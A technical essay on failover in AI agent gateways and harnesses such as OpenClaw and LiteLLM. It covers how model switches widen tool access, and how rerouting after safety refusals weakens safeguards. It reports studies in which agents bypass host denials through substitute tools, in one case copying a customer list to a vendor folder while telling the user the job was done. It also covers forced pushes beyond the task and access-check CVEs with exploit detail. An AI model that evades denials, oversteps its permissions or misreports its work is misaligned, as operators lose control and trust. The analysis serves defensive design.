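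### When a gateway makes the switch

OpenClaw can recompute the list only when it makes the switch itself. OpenClaw's *Configuration* includes a sample provider called `custom-proxy`, with a local address and a LiteLLM key. With this setup, OpenClaw treats `custom-proxy` as the provider, whichever company's model answers.

Suppose LiteLLM then fails over from one company's model to another's. The agent put its tool list in the request before the switch, and OpenClaw still has the same provider name, so nothing triggers a new list. Unless the gateway filters tools itself, the new model receives the old model's list.

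If both OpenClaw and the gateway can fail over, the same installation can therefore have two problems. The agent can gain tools when OpenClaw switches models, and a less trusted model can inherit too many tools when the gateway switches. The simplest remedy is to let only one of them fail over, and to put any tool rules that depend on the model in whichever one does.

### Tools that the provider runs

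Some providers offer hosted tools, such as web search, which run on the provider's servers while the model is answering. The agent program cannot block an individual call, because the provider has already run it by the time the answer arrives.

An allowlist of the agent's own tools may not cover a provider's built-in tools. An earlier version of OpenClaw dropped its own `web_search` tool when the search built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was available, and it did so before applying the allow and deny lists. A rule denying `web_search` then had nothing to remove, so an operator who wanted no searching had to make sure the built-in search was also off.

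A failover could move the agent from a provider without hosted search to one with it, and details from a private conversation could end up in search queries. A gateway can usually prevent this, because most providers run a hosted tool only if the request enables it. But the gateway has to recognise each provider's name for the tool and remove the tool from the request before sending it.

### Repeating an action after a failure

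Failover can also make an agent repeat something it was allowed to do only once. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay an invoice once, but a tool allowlist would also permit a second payment.

The risk of repeating an action depends on how much of the work restarts. A gateway resends one model request, which includes the results of earlier tool calls, so the new model receives the record that the agent has paid the invoice. An agent program that restarts the whole turn from the user's message loses those results, so the agent may pay again. Hosted tools are a risk in both cases, because the provider may have run one just before the connection failed.

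OpenClaw switches credentials or models only if it has evidence that repeating the original attempt is safe. An earlier version of the code records whether an attempt sent any messages, what they contained and who received them. When OpenClaw retries on the same model, it continues from the saved conversation and tells the agent to inspect any interrupted action before repeating it. Requiring evidence before a switch is sensible, but an agent that has already acted may stop with an error even though a working fallback is available.

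Interrupted actions are the hardest case, because a timeout doesn't show whether the action went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compares agents that simply retry with agents that first check whether the action took effect. Those that retried without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded, especially when faults were frequent. Those that checked first repeated far fewer and still completed most of their tasks. The paper recommends that tools accept idempotency keys, unique labels that let a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. It also warns that testing only for final success can miss the problem, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe path.

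A replay check makes failover less likely once an agent has started acting, but it doesn't prevent tool widening. An agent that hasn't acted yet passes the check and can still gain three tools from the fallback model.

### When the agent picks its own substitute

An agent can also fail over between tools without a fallback list. If one tool fails, the model may try another that does much the same thing.

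*Recovery Gone Too Far* (Liwen Wang and colleagues, 2026), summarised in *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), studies agents that turn to a substitute when a tool suffers an ordinary fault, such as a rate limit. No attacker is involved, and nobody has told the agent that the substitute is off limits. Whether the agent goes too far depends on the state of what it is working on. For example, a forced push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository, may be harmless if the agent wrote all the recent changes, but can destroy a colleague's work if it didn't.

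Agents went beyond their task in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios. The substitute call could do harm in all of these scenarios, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary fault ends badly. They show a limit of tool allowlists, which can permit or deny a forced push but can't base that decision on whose work it would erase. Wang and colleagues propose a monitor that withholds the substitute call once, which presumably gives the agent a chance to reconsider. If the agent can repeat the call, though, the monitor is weaker than a permission check.

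To study what happens when a policy makes the first tool fail, Lian and colleagues built 43 scenarios in which one tool call fails and a second tool can achieve the same effect. In some runs the call failed because of a technical fault, and in others because the host (the program running the agent) had denied the action. They also varied whether the agent saw a recovery hint, a sentence suggesting another way to finish the task. Developers write such hints to help agents get past broken tools.

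In 23,056 runs across nine models, the agents mostly respected a denial that came without a hint. For seven of the models, adding a one-sentence hint raised the share of denials they bypassed from 3–30% to 46–100%.

In a demonstration with real software, a user asked the agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. The host denied the `move_file` call with a hint to use `write_file`. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then used a third tool, `copy_file`, in nine of ten runs, and each time told the user the job was done. Without the hint, it never did this. The host's rule covered only `move_file`, so it allowed the `copy_file` calls. After the researchers extended the rule to every tool that could write to the folder, the customer list never reached it in the 60 runs where the host denied a call.

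Any policy that consists of tool names has to account for different tools that can have the same effect. Removing `write` from an agent's list does little if `exec` or `apply_patch` remains, because the agent can still use either one to change files. Taking the intersection of several lists doesn't help if they all contain the same substitute tool.

Lian and colleagues also tested defences on four of the models. When denials included hints, the agents bypassed 63% of high-risk denials, such as a refusal to disable multi-factor authentication. Removing hints from denials, while leaving them on technical faults, cut this to 18%. Having the host record what it had denied, and block any other tool that would have the same effect, cut it to zero. With both measures in place, the agents still recovered from 82% of ordinary faults, compared with 83% without any defence. Using a second AI model to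 review each call reduced bypasses to 7%, but the agents then recovered from only 9% of faults.

The zero follows from the experiment's design, in which the host could always recognise the forbidden effect. A real host would need a reliable way to recognise it. It would also have to keep its record of denials through a model failover, or the fallback model could do what the host had just stopped the first model from doing.

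### The same tools with a different model

A failover can make an agent's tools more dangerous even if the tool list stays the same, because models differ in how easily text in a file, web page or error message can mislead them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in such text, hoping the agent will follow them. An operator might reasonably use a `byProvider` rule to allow `exec` for a model that resists these attacks and deny it to one that doesn't.

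Lian and colleagues tested honest hints, so their results aren't injection rates. They do show how differently models can respond to the same text when they have the same tools:

| Model | High-risk denials bypassed, no hint | High-risk denials bypassed, with hint | Recovery from ordinary faults, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 35% | 96% | 99% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 6% | 78% | 95% |
| gpt-6-luna | 18% | 72% | 94% |
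| deepseek-flash | 12% | 7% | 43% |

If an agent failed over from deepseek-flash to gpt-4o-mini in these scenarios, it would bypass 96% of high-risk denials instead of 7%, without any change to its tools. But deepseek-flash recovered from fewer than half of the ordinary faults, so an operator who chose it as the safer fallback would get an agent that often fails to recover when a tool breaks.

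## What happens when a refusal triggers the switch?

When a request times out, a gateway can reasonably send it to another model, because a timeout doesn't indicate whether the request is permitted. A refusal, however, is the provider's policy decision not to serve the request. A gateway that treats both as failures will send the refused request to the next model.

An allowlist of models doesn't prevent a gateway from sending a refused request to another model. Suppose a caller may use A and B, and B answers a request that A declined. The switch doesn't widen the set of models the caller may use, but the caller still gets an answer that A's provider decided to withhold. To control this, a gateway needs a rule about which errors justify a switch.

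### How a refusal reaches the gateway

Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal as a successful response (HTTP status 200) with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as cyber or biology. A gateway that fails over only on error codes would pass the refusal to the caller without trying a fallback.

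OpenAI's API returns some refusals as errors. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the error code `cyber_policy`, which can arrive partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a separate check on whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly. If that check blocks a request before the answer starts, the API returns status 403 with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`.

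Salesforce's gateway fails over from OpenAI to Azure on certain status codes, including 403. A gateway that applied this rule without reading the more specific code would treat a safety stop as a credential problem and continue the conversation through another company. OpenAI tells developers to match the specific code and not to retry the blocked work automatically.

A model can also decline a request without a classifier being involved. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two cases but lists the same stop reason for both. If a model writes that it won't help, a gateway will usually process it as an ordinary answer, so refusal fallbacks cover only the refusals that software can recognise.

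### LiteLLM's content-policy list

LiteLLM converts different providers' policy errors into one error type, then looks for a replacement model in its content-policy fallback list. In one sample configuration, when OpenAI's models on Azure decline a request, LiteLLM sends it to Claude Opus 5. LiteLLM checks that the caller may use the replacement model, but it doesn't compare the two providers' content policies.

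The separate content-policy list suggests that an operator could allow fallbacks for outages but not for refusals. LiteLLM's documentation doesn't make clear whether leaving that list empty is enough to prevent fallbacks after refusals. When a prompt is too long and no rule for long prompts matches, the router uses the general list. If refusals work the same way, an empty content-policy list would not stop the router from sending a refused prompt to another model.

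The fields that record a fallback in LiteLLM's spending logs don't include the reason. An auditor can see from them that B answered a request for A, but not whether A was down or had refused it.

### Anthropic's fallback to another Claude model

Anthropic's API offers a fallback that, unlike ordinary failover, is triggered only when a classifier declines a request. Rate limits, overloads and server errors go back to the caller. Developers have to opt in, and can either let Anthropic choose the replacement model based on the refusal category or name up to three models to try in order.

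Anthropic limits which models a developer can name. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the permitted replacements:

| Model that declined | Permitted replacements |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 5, Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |

The reason is that each model's safeguards should match its capabilities. An answer from a less capable model may give an attacker less help, so Anthropic can let Opus 4.8 answer some requests that it doesn't want Fable 5 to answer. The replacement can also refuse, and if every model refuses, the caller gets the last refusal. Anthropic recommends no replacement for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

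After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour, provided those requests also allow fallbacks. This avoids repeating a refusal on every turn, but a single flagged message can also move the ordinary work that follows to a weaker model. The later replies still name the model that answered, but they don't carry the marker that shows a handoff, because no model declined those requests.

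The refusal and the switch both happen after the gateway has sent the request. If a gateway allows only Fable 5 but forwards the client's fallback setting unchecked, the caller can get an answer from Opus 4.8, which isn't on the allowlist. A gateway can check replacements that the client names. If the client leaves the choice to Anthropic, the request doesn't name any to check, so to be safe the gateway would have to require permission for every possible replacement or remove the setting.

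Anthropic's consumer products switch models automatically by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for biology and the development of frontier language models. The user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

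The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. If an agent browses the web, whoever writes a page it reads might be able to move the agent to a weaker model.

OpenAI has used a similar design. According to its *Cyber Safety*, the company routed high-risk traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme for trusted users.

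### What a fallback does to a test score

Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets researchers turn on Anthropic's fallback when they test a Claude model. Without the fallback, a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure at the task, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. But turning it on means another model may produce part of the score, so a researcher who tests Fable 5 on a cybersecurity task could be measuring a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

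Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks in each sample, so researchers can separate the mixed results. They can also count a refusal as an error instead of a wrong answer. UK AISI warns that the refusal category is lost when a fallback answers. Anthropic's current documentation shows the category in the handoff marker, so the warning may describe an earlier version of the API.

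### OpenClaw stops at a final refusal

In OpenClaw, a final refusal from a provider ends the turn. OpenClaw doesn't try to recover or switch to an unrelated model. The user's next message normally starts a new turn.

The rule covers only final refusals because Anthropic's fallback may run first. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the program turns that fallback on for every direct request made with an API key to one of five recent Claude models. The replacement doesn't have to be in the operator's fallback chain. The documentation makes no exception for a user who has chosen an exact model, so a refusal could apparently switch that user to another model even though an outage would not. The setting doesn't apply to requests sent through a proxy, so an agent behind a gateway gets an error instead.

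OpenClaw makes one exception of its own. After certain cybersecurity refusals from OpenAI, it retries once with Daybreak Blue, a form of access that reduces refusals for approved defenders. In OpenClaw's built-in runtime, the retry goes to a designated model under these conditions:

- OpenAI's error identifies the refusal as a cyber-policy one. Refusal text without that label isn't enough.
- OpenClaw has evidence that a retry won't repeat a tool call or a message.
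- The designated model is different from the one that refused.
- The user or operator hasn't locked the choice of model.
- The feature is on.

If the retry fails before doing any work, OpenClaw reports the original refusal and doesn't try the other fallbacks. The next turn goes back to the selected model.

The third condition compares model names, but two names can refer to the same model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes the designated model as an alias that currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol refuses a request under its own name, the retry can reach the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

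OpenClaw's *Codex runtime behavior* describes a different kind of retry for sessions that run through Codex. It keeps the same model and changes only the access programme, to Daybreak Blue, for one turn. Locking the model doesn't prevent this, because the model stays the same. Before retrying, OpenClaw checks that OpenAI lists Daybreak Blue as available for that account and model. If it isn't available, the original refusal stands.

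The Codex version is harder for a gateway to control because the provider, model, account and network address all stay the same. Neither a model allowlist nor a list of routes as Wang and Tian define them can detect the change. A policy that distinguishes ordinary access from access with reduced safeguards must also include the access programme.

### Who may use Daybreak Blue

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI reviews each application. Approved users may use it only for defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not offer it to customers or other outside users, directly or through a proxy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), individual accounts have also needed hardware security keys since September 1, 2026.

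Approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, and OpenAI warns that knowing the model's name doesn't give anyone access. Even after approval, refusals are reduced only if an administrator enables Daybreak for a user or project and each request uses it. In the Codex app, the setting is off by default. With OpenClaw's automatic retry, a refusal triggers this otherwise deliberate step, although OpenAI still decides whether the account qualifies.

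If a shared gateway sends everyone's requests through one approved project, OpenAI's project controls can't distinguish an approved security engineer from a colleague in another department, so the gateway itself has to limit access to approved users. OpenAI advises companies to enable Daybreak only for internal projects and approved groups.

OpenAI lists reduced refusals under Daybreak Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. A retry on either of those two would probably end in the same refusal.

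### When the agent's own behaviour is the concern

OpenClaw treats OpenAI's misalignment stop more strictly than an ordinary refusal. OpenAI's monitor checks for problems in consequential work, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. A flag means someone should review what the agent did, but it doesn't establish that the user broke a rule, or even that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

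When OpenAI stops a conversation for this reason, OpenClaw halts further work, keeps any findings OpenAI supplied and holds queued messages. In supported sessions, the user can review the findings and the exact message that would continue the work, then choose whether to send it. Approval covers only that session and those findings. The hold ends once OpenAI accepts the continuation, but messages already waiting still need separate review.

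This way to continue isn't available for ordinary requests with an API key or for private conversations that OpenClaw doesn't save. OpenAI's API has no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

Failing over after the stop would defeat its purpose, because another provider's model would receive the same conversation and perhaps the same tools, and OpenAI's monitor would no longer cover what happened. The stop also can't undo what the agent has already done. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may have deleted a file before anyone learns of the concern.

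### Comparing the designs

These designs differ in who chose the replacement, which safeguards and access conditions apply to it, and how anyone can find out about the switch.

| Design | Who chose the replacement | Safeguards and access conditions | Record of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, content-policy list | Operator | The second provider's own, plus a check of the caller's allowlist | Original model and number of fallbacks in the spending log |
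| Anthropic's API | Anthropic, or the developer from a permitted list | The replacement's own safeguards | The response names the model that answered |
| Claude's consumer products | Anthropic | The replacement's own safeguards | A notice and a label on the reply |
| Inspect | Researcher, from Anthropic's permitted list | The replacement's own safeguards | Both models, for each answer and sample |
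| OpenClaw, Anthropic fallback | Anthropic, after OpenClaw opts in | The replacement's own safeguards | A diagnostic on the message names both models |
| OpenClaw, built-in cyber retry | OpenClaw's developers, by default | Reduced safeguards, with OpenAI's approval | Unclear |
| OpenClaw, Codex cyber retry | The model stays the same | Reduced safeguards, with OpenAI's approval | An event marks the change in access |

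When Anthropic's fallback answers through OpenClaw, the diagnostic records both models. But if the refusal came before any output, the user isn't told about the switch and sees only a slower reply.

### Does rerouting undo the refusal?

The case for rerouting is that classifiers often stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defence, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a safety notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke a policy.

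Anthropic's billing rules suggest that mistaken refusals are more common in cybersecurity than in some other fields. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity. A mistaken refusal can be as disruptive as an outage for an agent halfway through repairing a vulnerable system.

The case against is that a chain which switches on every refusal declines a request only if all its models do. If D(m) is the set of requests that model m declines, then

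D(chain) = D(m₁) ∩ D(m₂) ∩ … ∩ D(mₙ).

The chain is therefore at least as permissive as its most permissive model, and it can be more permissive than any of them. If one model refuses dangerous biology requests but answers dangerous cyber requests, and another does the reverse, a chain of both will answer both kinds. The chain refuses only what every model in it refuses, and this intersection of refusals makes an agent less safe, whereas the intersection of tool lists made it safer.

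Failover after a refusal also reduces the number of legitimate requests that are wrongly declined. Suppose two classifiers each decline 5% of legitimate requests and 90% of harmful ones, and their decisions are independent. If requests declined by the first go to the second, the chain declines only 0.25% of legitimate requests, but it stops 81% of harmful ones instead of 90%. Real classifiers tend to react to similar features of a request, so both changes would probably be smaller.

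How much a switch matters also depends on what the replacement will do. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced cybersecurity requests, such as developing chains of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Moving to Daybreak Blue barely changed the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused nearly all of these requests. Moving to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which needs a separate, stricter approval called Daybreak Red, would change the result almost completely. The test covered only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue helps with everyday defence, where OpenAI expects most of its benefit.

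Rerouting is easiest to defend when the provider that declined the request has approved the alternative. Anthropic sets the safeguards on both the original model and the replacement, and OpenAI decides who gets Daybreak Blue. When a fallback list crosses companies, neither provider has agreed to handle requests the other declines. An operator may still have a good reason to write such a list, but should compare the two providers' policies first.

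### When a refusal looks like a fault

Every rule about refusals depends on recognising them. OpenClaw stops at a final refusal but moves to the next model after most errors that it can't identify. If a provider changed its error format, or a proxy replaced a detailed refusal with a generic server error, OpenClaw could treat the refusal as a fault and send the request to another model, even though nobody had changed its stop rule.

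LiteLLM has the same weakness, because it uses the general fallback list for every error that it doesn't classify as a refusal or an overlong prompt. An operator may have chosen that list with only outages in mind. When an answer is streamed, a `cyber_policy` error can arrive partway through, and software that detects only an interrupted stream may try to finish the answer elsewhere.

Callers can also make the reverse mistake. When a Claude model declines a request and the replacement is rate-limited, Anthropic returns the original refusal, so the caller might conclude that no permitted model would answer. Anthropic reduces the confusion by naming a model the caller can try directly.

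Mistaking a refusal for a technical fault is harder to notice than the reverse, because the caller still gets an answer. A gateway is therefore safer if it switches models only for errors it can identify as technical and returns unknown errors to the caller. Some real outages will then reach the caller as errors until someone configures the gateway to identify them.

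## What happens when the access check itself fails or falls back?

To check access, a gateway has to recognise the caller's credential, look up the caller's permissions and find the name of the requested model. Any of these steps can fail, and the check's own fallback code can then let the caller do more than the policy allows.

When an access check can't produce a result, the gateway can either reject the request (fail closed), as PayPal's does, or let it through (fail open). LiteLLM offers failing open as an option so that people can keep working when, for example, a database is down.

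Researchers and users described four access-check faults in LiteLLM in 2026. In each, the gateway enforces the policy on its normal path but not on an alternative one. The faults resemble model failover in that respect, but they aren't cases of it, because no provider has to fail and the router doesn't replace one model with another.

All four faults are in LiteLLM, perhaps only because many people have examined it. Its code is public, and Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that the security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments.

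### A failed key check that still opened a session

LiteLLM connects agents to tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way for AI models to use external tools and data. Callers normally need a valid LiteLLM key to use these tools. But some tools belong to services such as GitHub, which issue their own credentials, called OAuth tokens. LiteLLM let a caller present one of these tokens instead of a key and passed it on to the service.

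A gateway usually can't validate another service's token by itself. LiteLLM therefore checked whether a credential was one of its own keys, and if that check failed, it treated the credential as a token for another service. A made-up credential also failed the check, so LiteLLM treated it the same way.

In CVE-2026-59822, the gateway's code replaced a failed access check with an empty identity and carried on, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. An outsider without a key could then list the gateway's tools and call them.

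Which tools the outsider could reach depended on the configuration. Shriki describes a setting that makes a set of tools available to every user. LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for low-risk tools such as calendars. An operator who turned it on presumably meant it for legitimate users, but it also covered the empty identity. Depending on the tool, an outsider could query a database, read a code repository or write files without involving a model.

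Corgea, a security company, blames the fallback rule rather than the practice of passing tokens on. This seems right, because a failed key check can mean that the caller holds another service's token or nothing valid at all, and LiteLLM treated both callers the same way. A made-up token would presumably still fail at a service that checked it. But if the gateway itself held the credential for a tool, there may have been no later check.

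LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.84.0. Operators who can't upgrade can turn off MCP or block requests to its web addresses before they reach the gateway.

The fix was probably available well before most people heard of the problem. LiteLLM had already reached version 1.85.0 in May, and the official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), dates from July 8. On July 9 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a note to the record saying that it knew of no exploitation but that attackers could automate an attack.

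CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). A copy of the alert on the Czech site Viry.cz gives "evidence of active exploitation" as the reason. Wiz also saw attackers use the flaw against its honeypots (decoy servers) and confirmed that hundreds of real internet-facing installations were exploitable.

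OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) lists a September 16 patching deadline for US federal agencies. In late November, it also showed a forecast of a 0.8% chance of exploitation over the next 30 days. Attackers had already used the flaw by then, so an operator who patched only according to such forecasts could have left it open.

### A restriction that also worked as a grant

A LiteLLM key can have a list of permitted endpoints. An endpoint, which LiteLLM's code calls a route, is a web address on the gateway that does one job, such as answering a chat request or creating a key. The key owner's role also determines which endpoints the owner may use, so the key should give access only to endpoints that both the list and the role permit.

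Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* traces CVE-2026-47101 to two checks that used the key's list in different ways. The role check passed a request if the role permitted the endpoint. If the role didn't, the check looked at the key's list and passed the request if the endpoint was there. It therefore passed everything in R ∪ L. The list check then passed only endpoints in L, or every endpoint if L was empty. A request had to pass both checks, so a key with a non-empty list could reach

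(R ∪ L) ∩ L = L.

The role no longer has any effect, and the key's list alone determines access. Ordinary users can create keys for themselves, and LiteLLM checked only that a new key belonged to the person creating it. A user could therefore create a key that listed administrator endpoints and use it to reach them.

Normal use wouldn't have revealed the fault. If the list is empty, the key reaches R, as it should. If the list only narrows the role, L is a subset of R, so L and R ∩ L are the same set. The result is wrong only when the list includes something the role forbids, and someone using the list as a restriction has no reason to try that.

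Obsidian Security combined the fault with two others to get from an ordinary account to running code on the gateway's server. The chain has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Obsidian Security describes the assumption behind the chain as "someone earlier already checked", and some of the administrator endpoints didn't check the caller's role again.

LiteLLM needed three changes to fix the problem, which Obsidian Security reported on February 19, 2026. The first, merged on April 9, stopped non-administrators from setting the list when they created or updated a key. Other functions could still write the same list, so LiteLLM made two more changes on April 24 to close those gaps. Version 1.83.14-stable, released the next day, was the first with the complete fix.

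Controlling who can write a list is hard because missing even one way of writing it defeats the control. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* describes a related list in LiteLLM 1.83.7 that could also open administrator endpoints. An ordinary user could still set it, because the gateway checked only one of the two places where a request could include it.

### An outage setting that made callers administrators

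LiteLLM stores keys in a database and keeps recently used ones in memory. When the database is down, it can't check a key that isn't in memory. Operators can turn on a setting that lets requests through anyway, presumably so that agents can keep using models during the outage.

STAR Labs found that in LiteLLM version 1.82.3, this setting could also give administrator access to a caller without a valid key. If any step of authentication raised an exception (the signal a program uses to report an error), LiteLLM passed it to a single handler. If the setting was on and the exception came from the database software, the handler returned the administrator's identity.

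To keep models available, the handler needed only an identity that could call them. An administrator can also create keys, so a caller treated as an administrator during a short outage could create a key that kept working after the database recovered.

The handler also defined an outage too broadly, counting any error from the database software, including a timeout when too many lookups were waiting. STAR Labs found that an outsider could cause such errors by overloading the database, and built a working attack. Callers can similarly trigger model fallbacks by sending long prompts.

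The fault affected only gateways whose operators had turned the setting on. The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition STAR Labs was preparing for, ruled the attack out because it needed this optional setting. According to STAR Labs, LiteLLM has since fixed the fault. An operator who isn't sure whether an older installation has the fix can turn the setting off.

### A model name the check couldn't find

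In April 2026, issue 26399 in LiteLLM's public GitHub tracker described requests for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models from several companies, that a key's model allowlist didn't restrict. An application can send LiteLLM a request in LiteLLM's standard format, which names the model in the request body, or in Bedrock's own format, which names it in the URL.

LiteLLM's access check looked for the model name in the request body and in several other providers' URLs, but not in Bedrock's. When it found no name, it skipped the comparison with the allowlist, and the gateway forwarded the request. A key limited to a few models could therefore use any Bedrock model available to the gateway.

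The person who filed the issue tested one restricted key on a gateway running version 1.83.3. Three standard endpoints rejected a request for Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't on the key's allowlist, but four Bedrock endpoints answered it. No provider had failed, and the gateway charged the usage to the restricted key as usual.

The gateway did have the model's name, which it recorded in its spending log. The code that forwards Bedrock requests already had a function for reading the name from the address, but the access check didn't use that function.

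A developer could get around the allowlist this way without meaning to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in Bedrock mode that uses these endpoints, so a developer who turned it on would get access to models that the same key couldn't use elsewhere.

As a fix, the issue proposes that LiteLLM read the model's name from the Bedrock address and translate it from Amazon's name to the operator's, which is the one on the allowlist. If LiteLLM found no translation, it would check Amazon's name against the allowlist instead. That check would normally fail, so LiteLLM would usually deny requests for models whose names it couldn't translate.

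It isn't clear whether LiteLLM has adopted this fix. The main branch still had the fault when the issue was opened. An operator can check an installation by requesting a forbidden model through a Bedrock endpoint with a restricted key. Until the operator knows the result, it is safer to block those endpoints in front of the gateway.

A broader fix would be to reject any request for a model if the access check can't find the model's name. Some endpoints, such as the one that creates keys, don't involve a model, so developers would have to mark which endpoints need a name. New endpoints should need one by default.

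### Gateways with no administrator key

A missing administrator key had an even larger effect. LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's credential, and setting it also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a gateway without a master key gave every caller administrator rights.

In February 2026, Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways and tested whether they accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin*, 2026). Of these, 294 (9.6%) did. Among them, 191 had no master key at all and would have accepted anything, while the other 103 still used the example key.

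The 294 gateways were open because of how their operators had set them up, not because of CVE-2026-59822. That MCP flaw could affect even a gateway with a strong master key. The scan covered only gateways reachable from the public internet, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is inside company networks.

A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz believes that most were honeypots or test systems, so the two scans don't give a reliable trend.

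LiteLLM's security policy treats a missing master key as a setup mistake, not a vulnerability. Operators bear some responsibility, since the setup guide tells them to replace the example key. But a gateway that accepts everyone also works for authorized users, so an operator who forgot the key might never notice. If the gateway didn't work without a key, the operator would find out on the first request. Upgrading doesn't protect a gateway that still uses the example key, because the key stays valid until someone changes it.

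### When a team's access group overrides a member's limit

In 2026, a LiteLLM contributor proposed letting administrators set a separate model limit for each member of a team, though the code may never have reached users. According to a review comment on GitHub, members could get around this limit. When a model fell outside a member's limit, the proposed code went on to check the team's access groups, which are labels for sets of models, and that check ignored the limit.

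In the comment's example, an administrator limits a user to `gpt-4o-mini`, but the team also has an access group containing `gpt-4` and `claude-3`, so the user can use all three models. The programmer did this on purpose. According to a note in the code, access groups belong to the team as a whole. The reviewer asked for a warning in the documentation because an administrator who set the limit to control costs or meet a compliance rule might not expect the exception.

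Suppose T is the team's own list, M is the member's limit and G is what the access groups add. The proposal amounted to

(T ∩ M) ∪ G,

while LiteLLM's current documentation describes

(T ∪ G) ∩ M.

A group can still add models that aren't on the team's list, but a member's limit now applies to those models too. In the example, the user would get only `gpt-4o-mini`. The proposal was still open in April 2026, so the comment doesn't show that any released version let members use models outside their limits.

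Another comment on the same proposal found that removing a model from a team could give a member more access. Suppose a team has `gpt-4`, `gpt-3.5` and `gpt-4o`, and a member may use only `gpt-4o`. If an administrator removes `gpt-4o` from the team, the member should have no models left. The proposed code would instead give the member all the team's remaining models, `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5`.

The programmer also had a reason for falling back to the team's list. In LiteLLM, an empty list means no restriction, so returning one would have let the member use every model on the gateway. Falling back to the team's list was also wrong, but less harmful. The underlying problem is that an empty list can't mean both "no limit" and "no models". LiteLLM has a special value, `no-default-models`, that denies everything, but it works only in a user's own list.

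The review also found a mistake that made access too narrow. Automated services can have team keys that don't belong to any member. The proposed code let an administrator create such a key with the team's full list of models, but allowed only the team's default models when the service used the key. Someone would probably have noticed that error quickly, because the service would have stopped working.

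### How the faults compare

| Fault | Intended rule | Alternative path | Resulting permission | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59822 | Callers need a valid key, or a token for an outside service | LiteLLM treated any failed key as an outside token | An empty identity that could use tools | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-47101 | A key's list narrows what its owner's role permits | The role check also accepted anything on the list | Administrator endpoints | Complete in 1.83.14-stable |
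| Database setting | Requests continue during an outage | Any database error counted as an outage | The administrator's identity | After 1.82.3 |
| Issue 26399 | A key can use only the models on its allowlist | LiteLLM skipped the check if it found no model name | Any Bedrock model available to the gateway | Unclear |

In all four of these cases, and in most of the related ones, the code made one of three mistakes.

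The code can treat a missing value as permission, as happened with the Bedrock model name and the master key. This can also be deliberate, as with LiteLLM's `all-team-models` value, which applies a team's limits to its keys. According to LiteLLM's documentation, the value places no restriction on a key that has no team, although the key owner's limits still apply. An administrator who knows this can plan for it, but might still overlook a key created without a team.

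The code can also treat an exception as success, as the MCP and database code did. Programmers learn to handle exceptions so that a program can continue, which is right for a router, where an error from one provider is a good reason to try another. In an access check, however, an exception may mean that the caller isn't allowed in. The exception in the MCP code meant exactly that, but the code continued anyway. The database exception was more ambiguous, since the caller might have had a valid key that LiteLLM couldn't look up.

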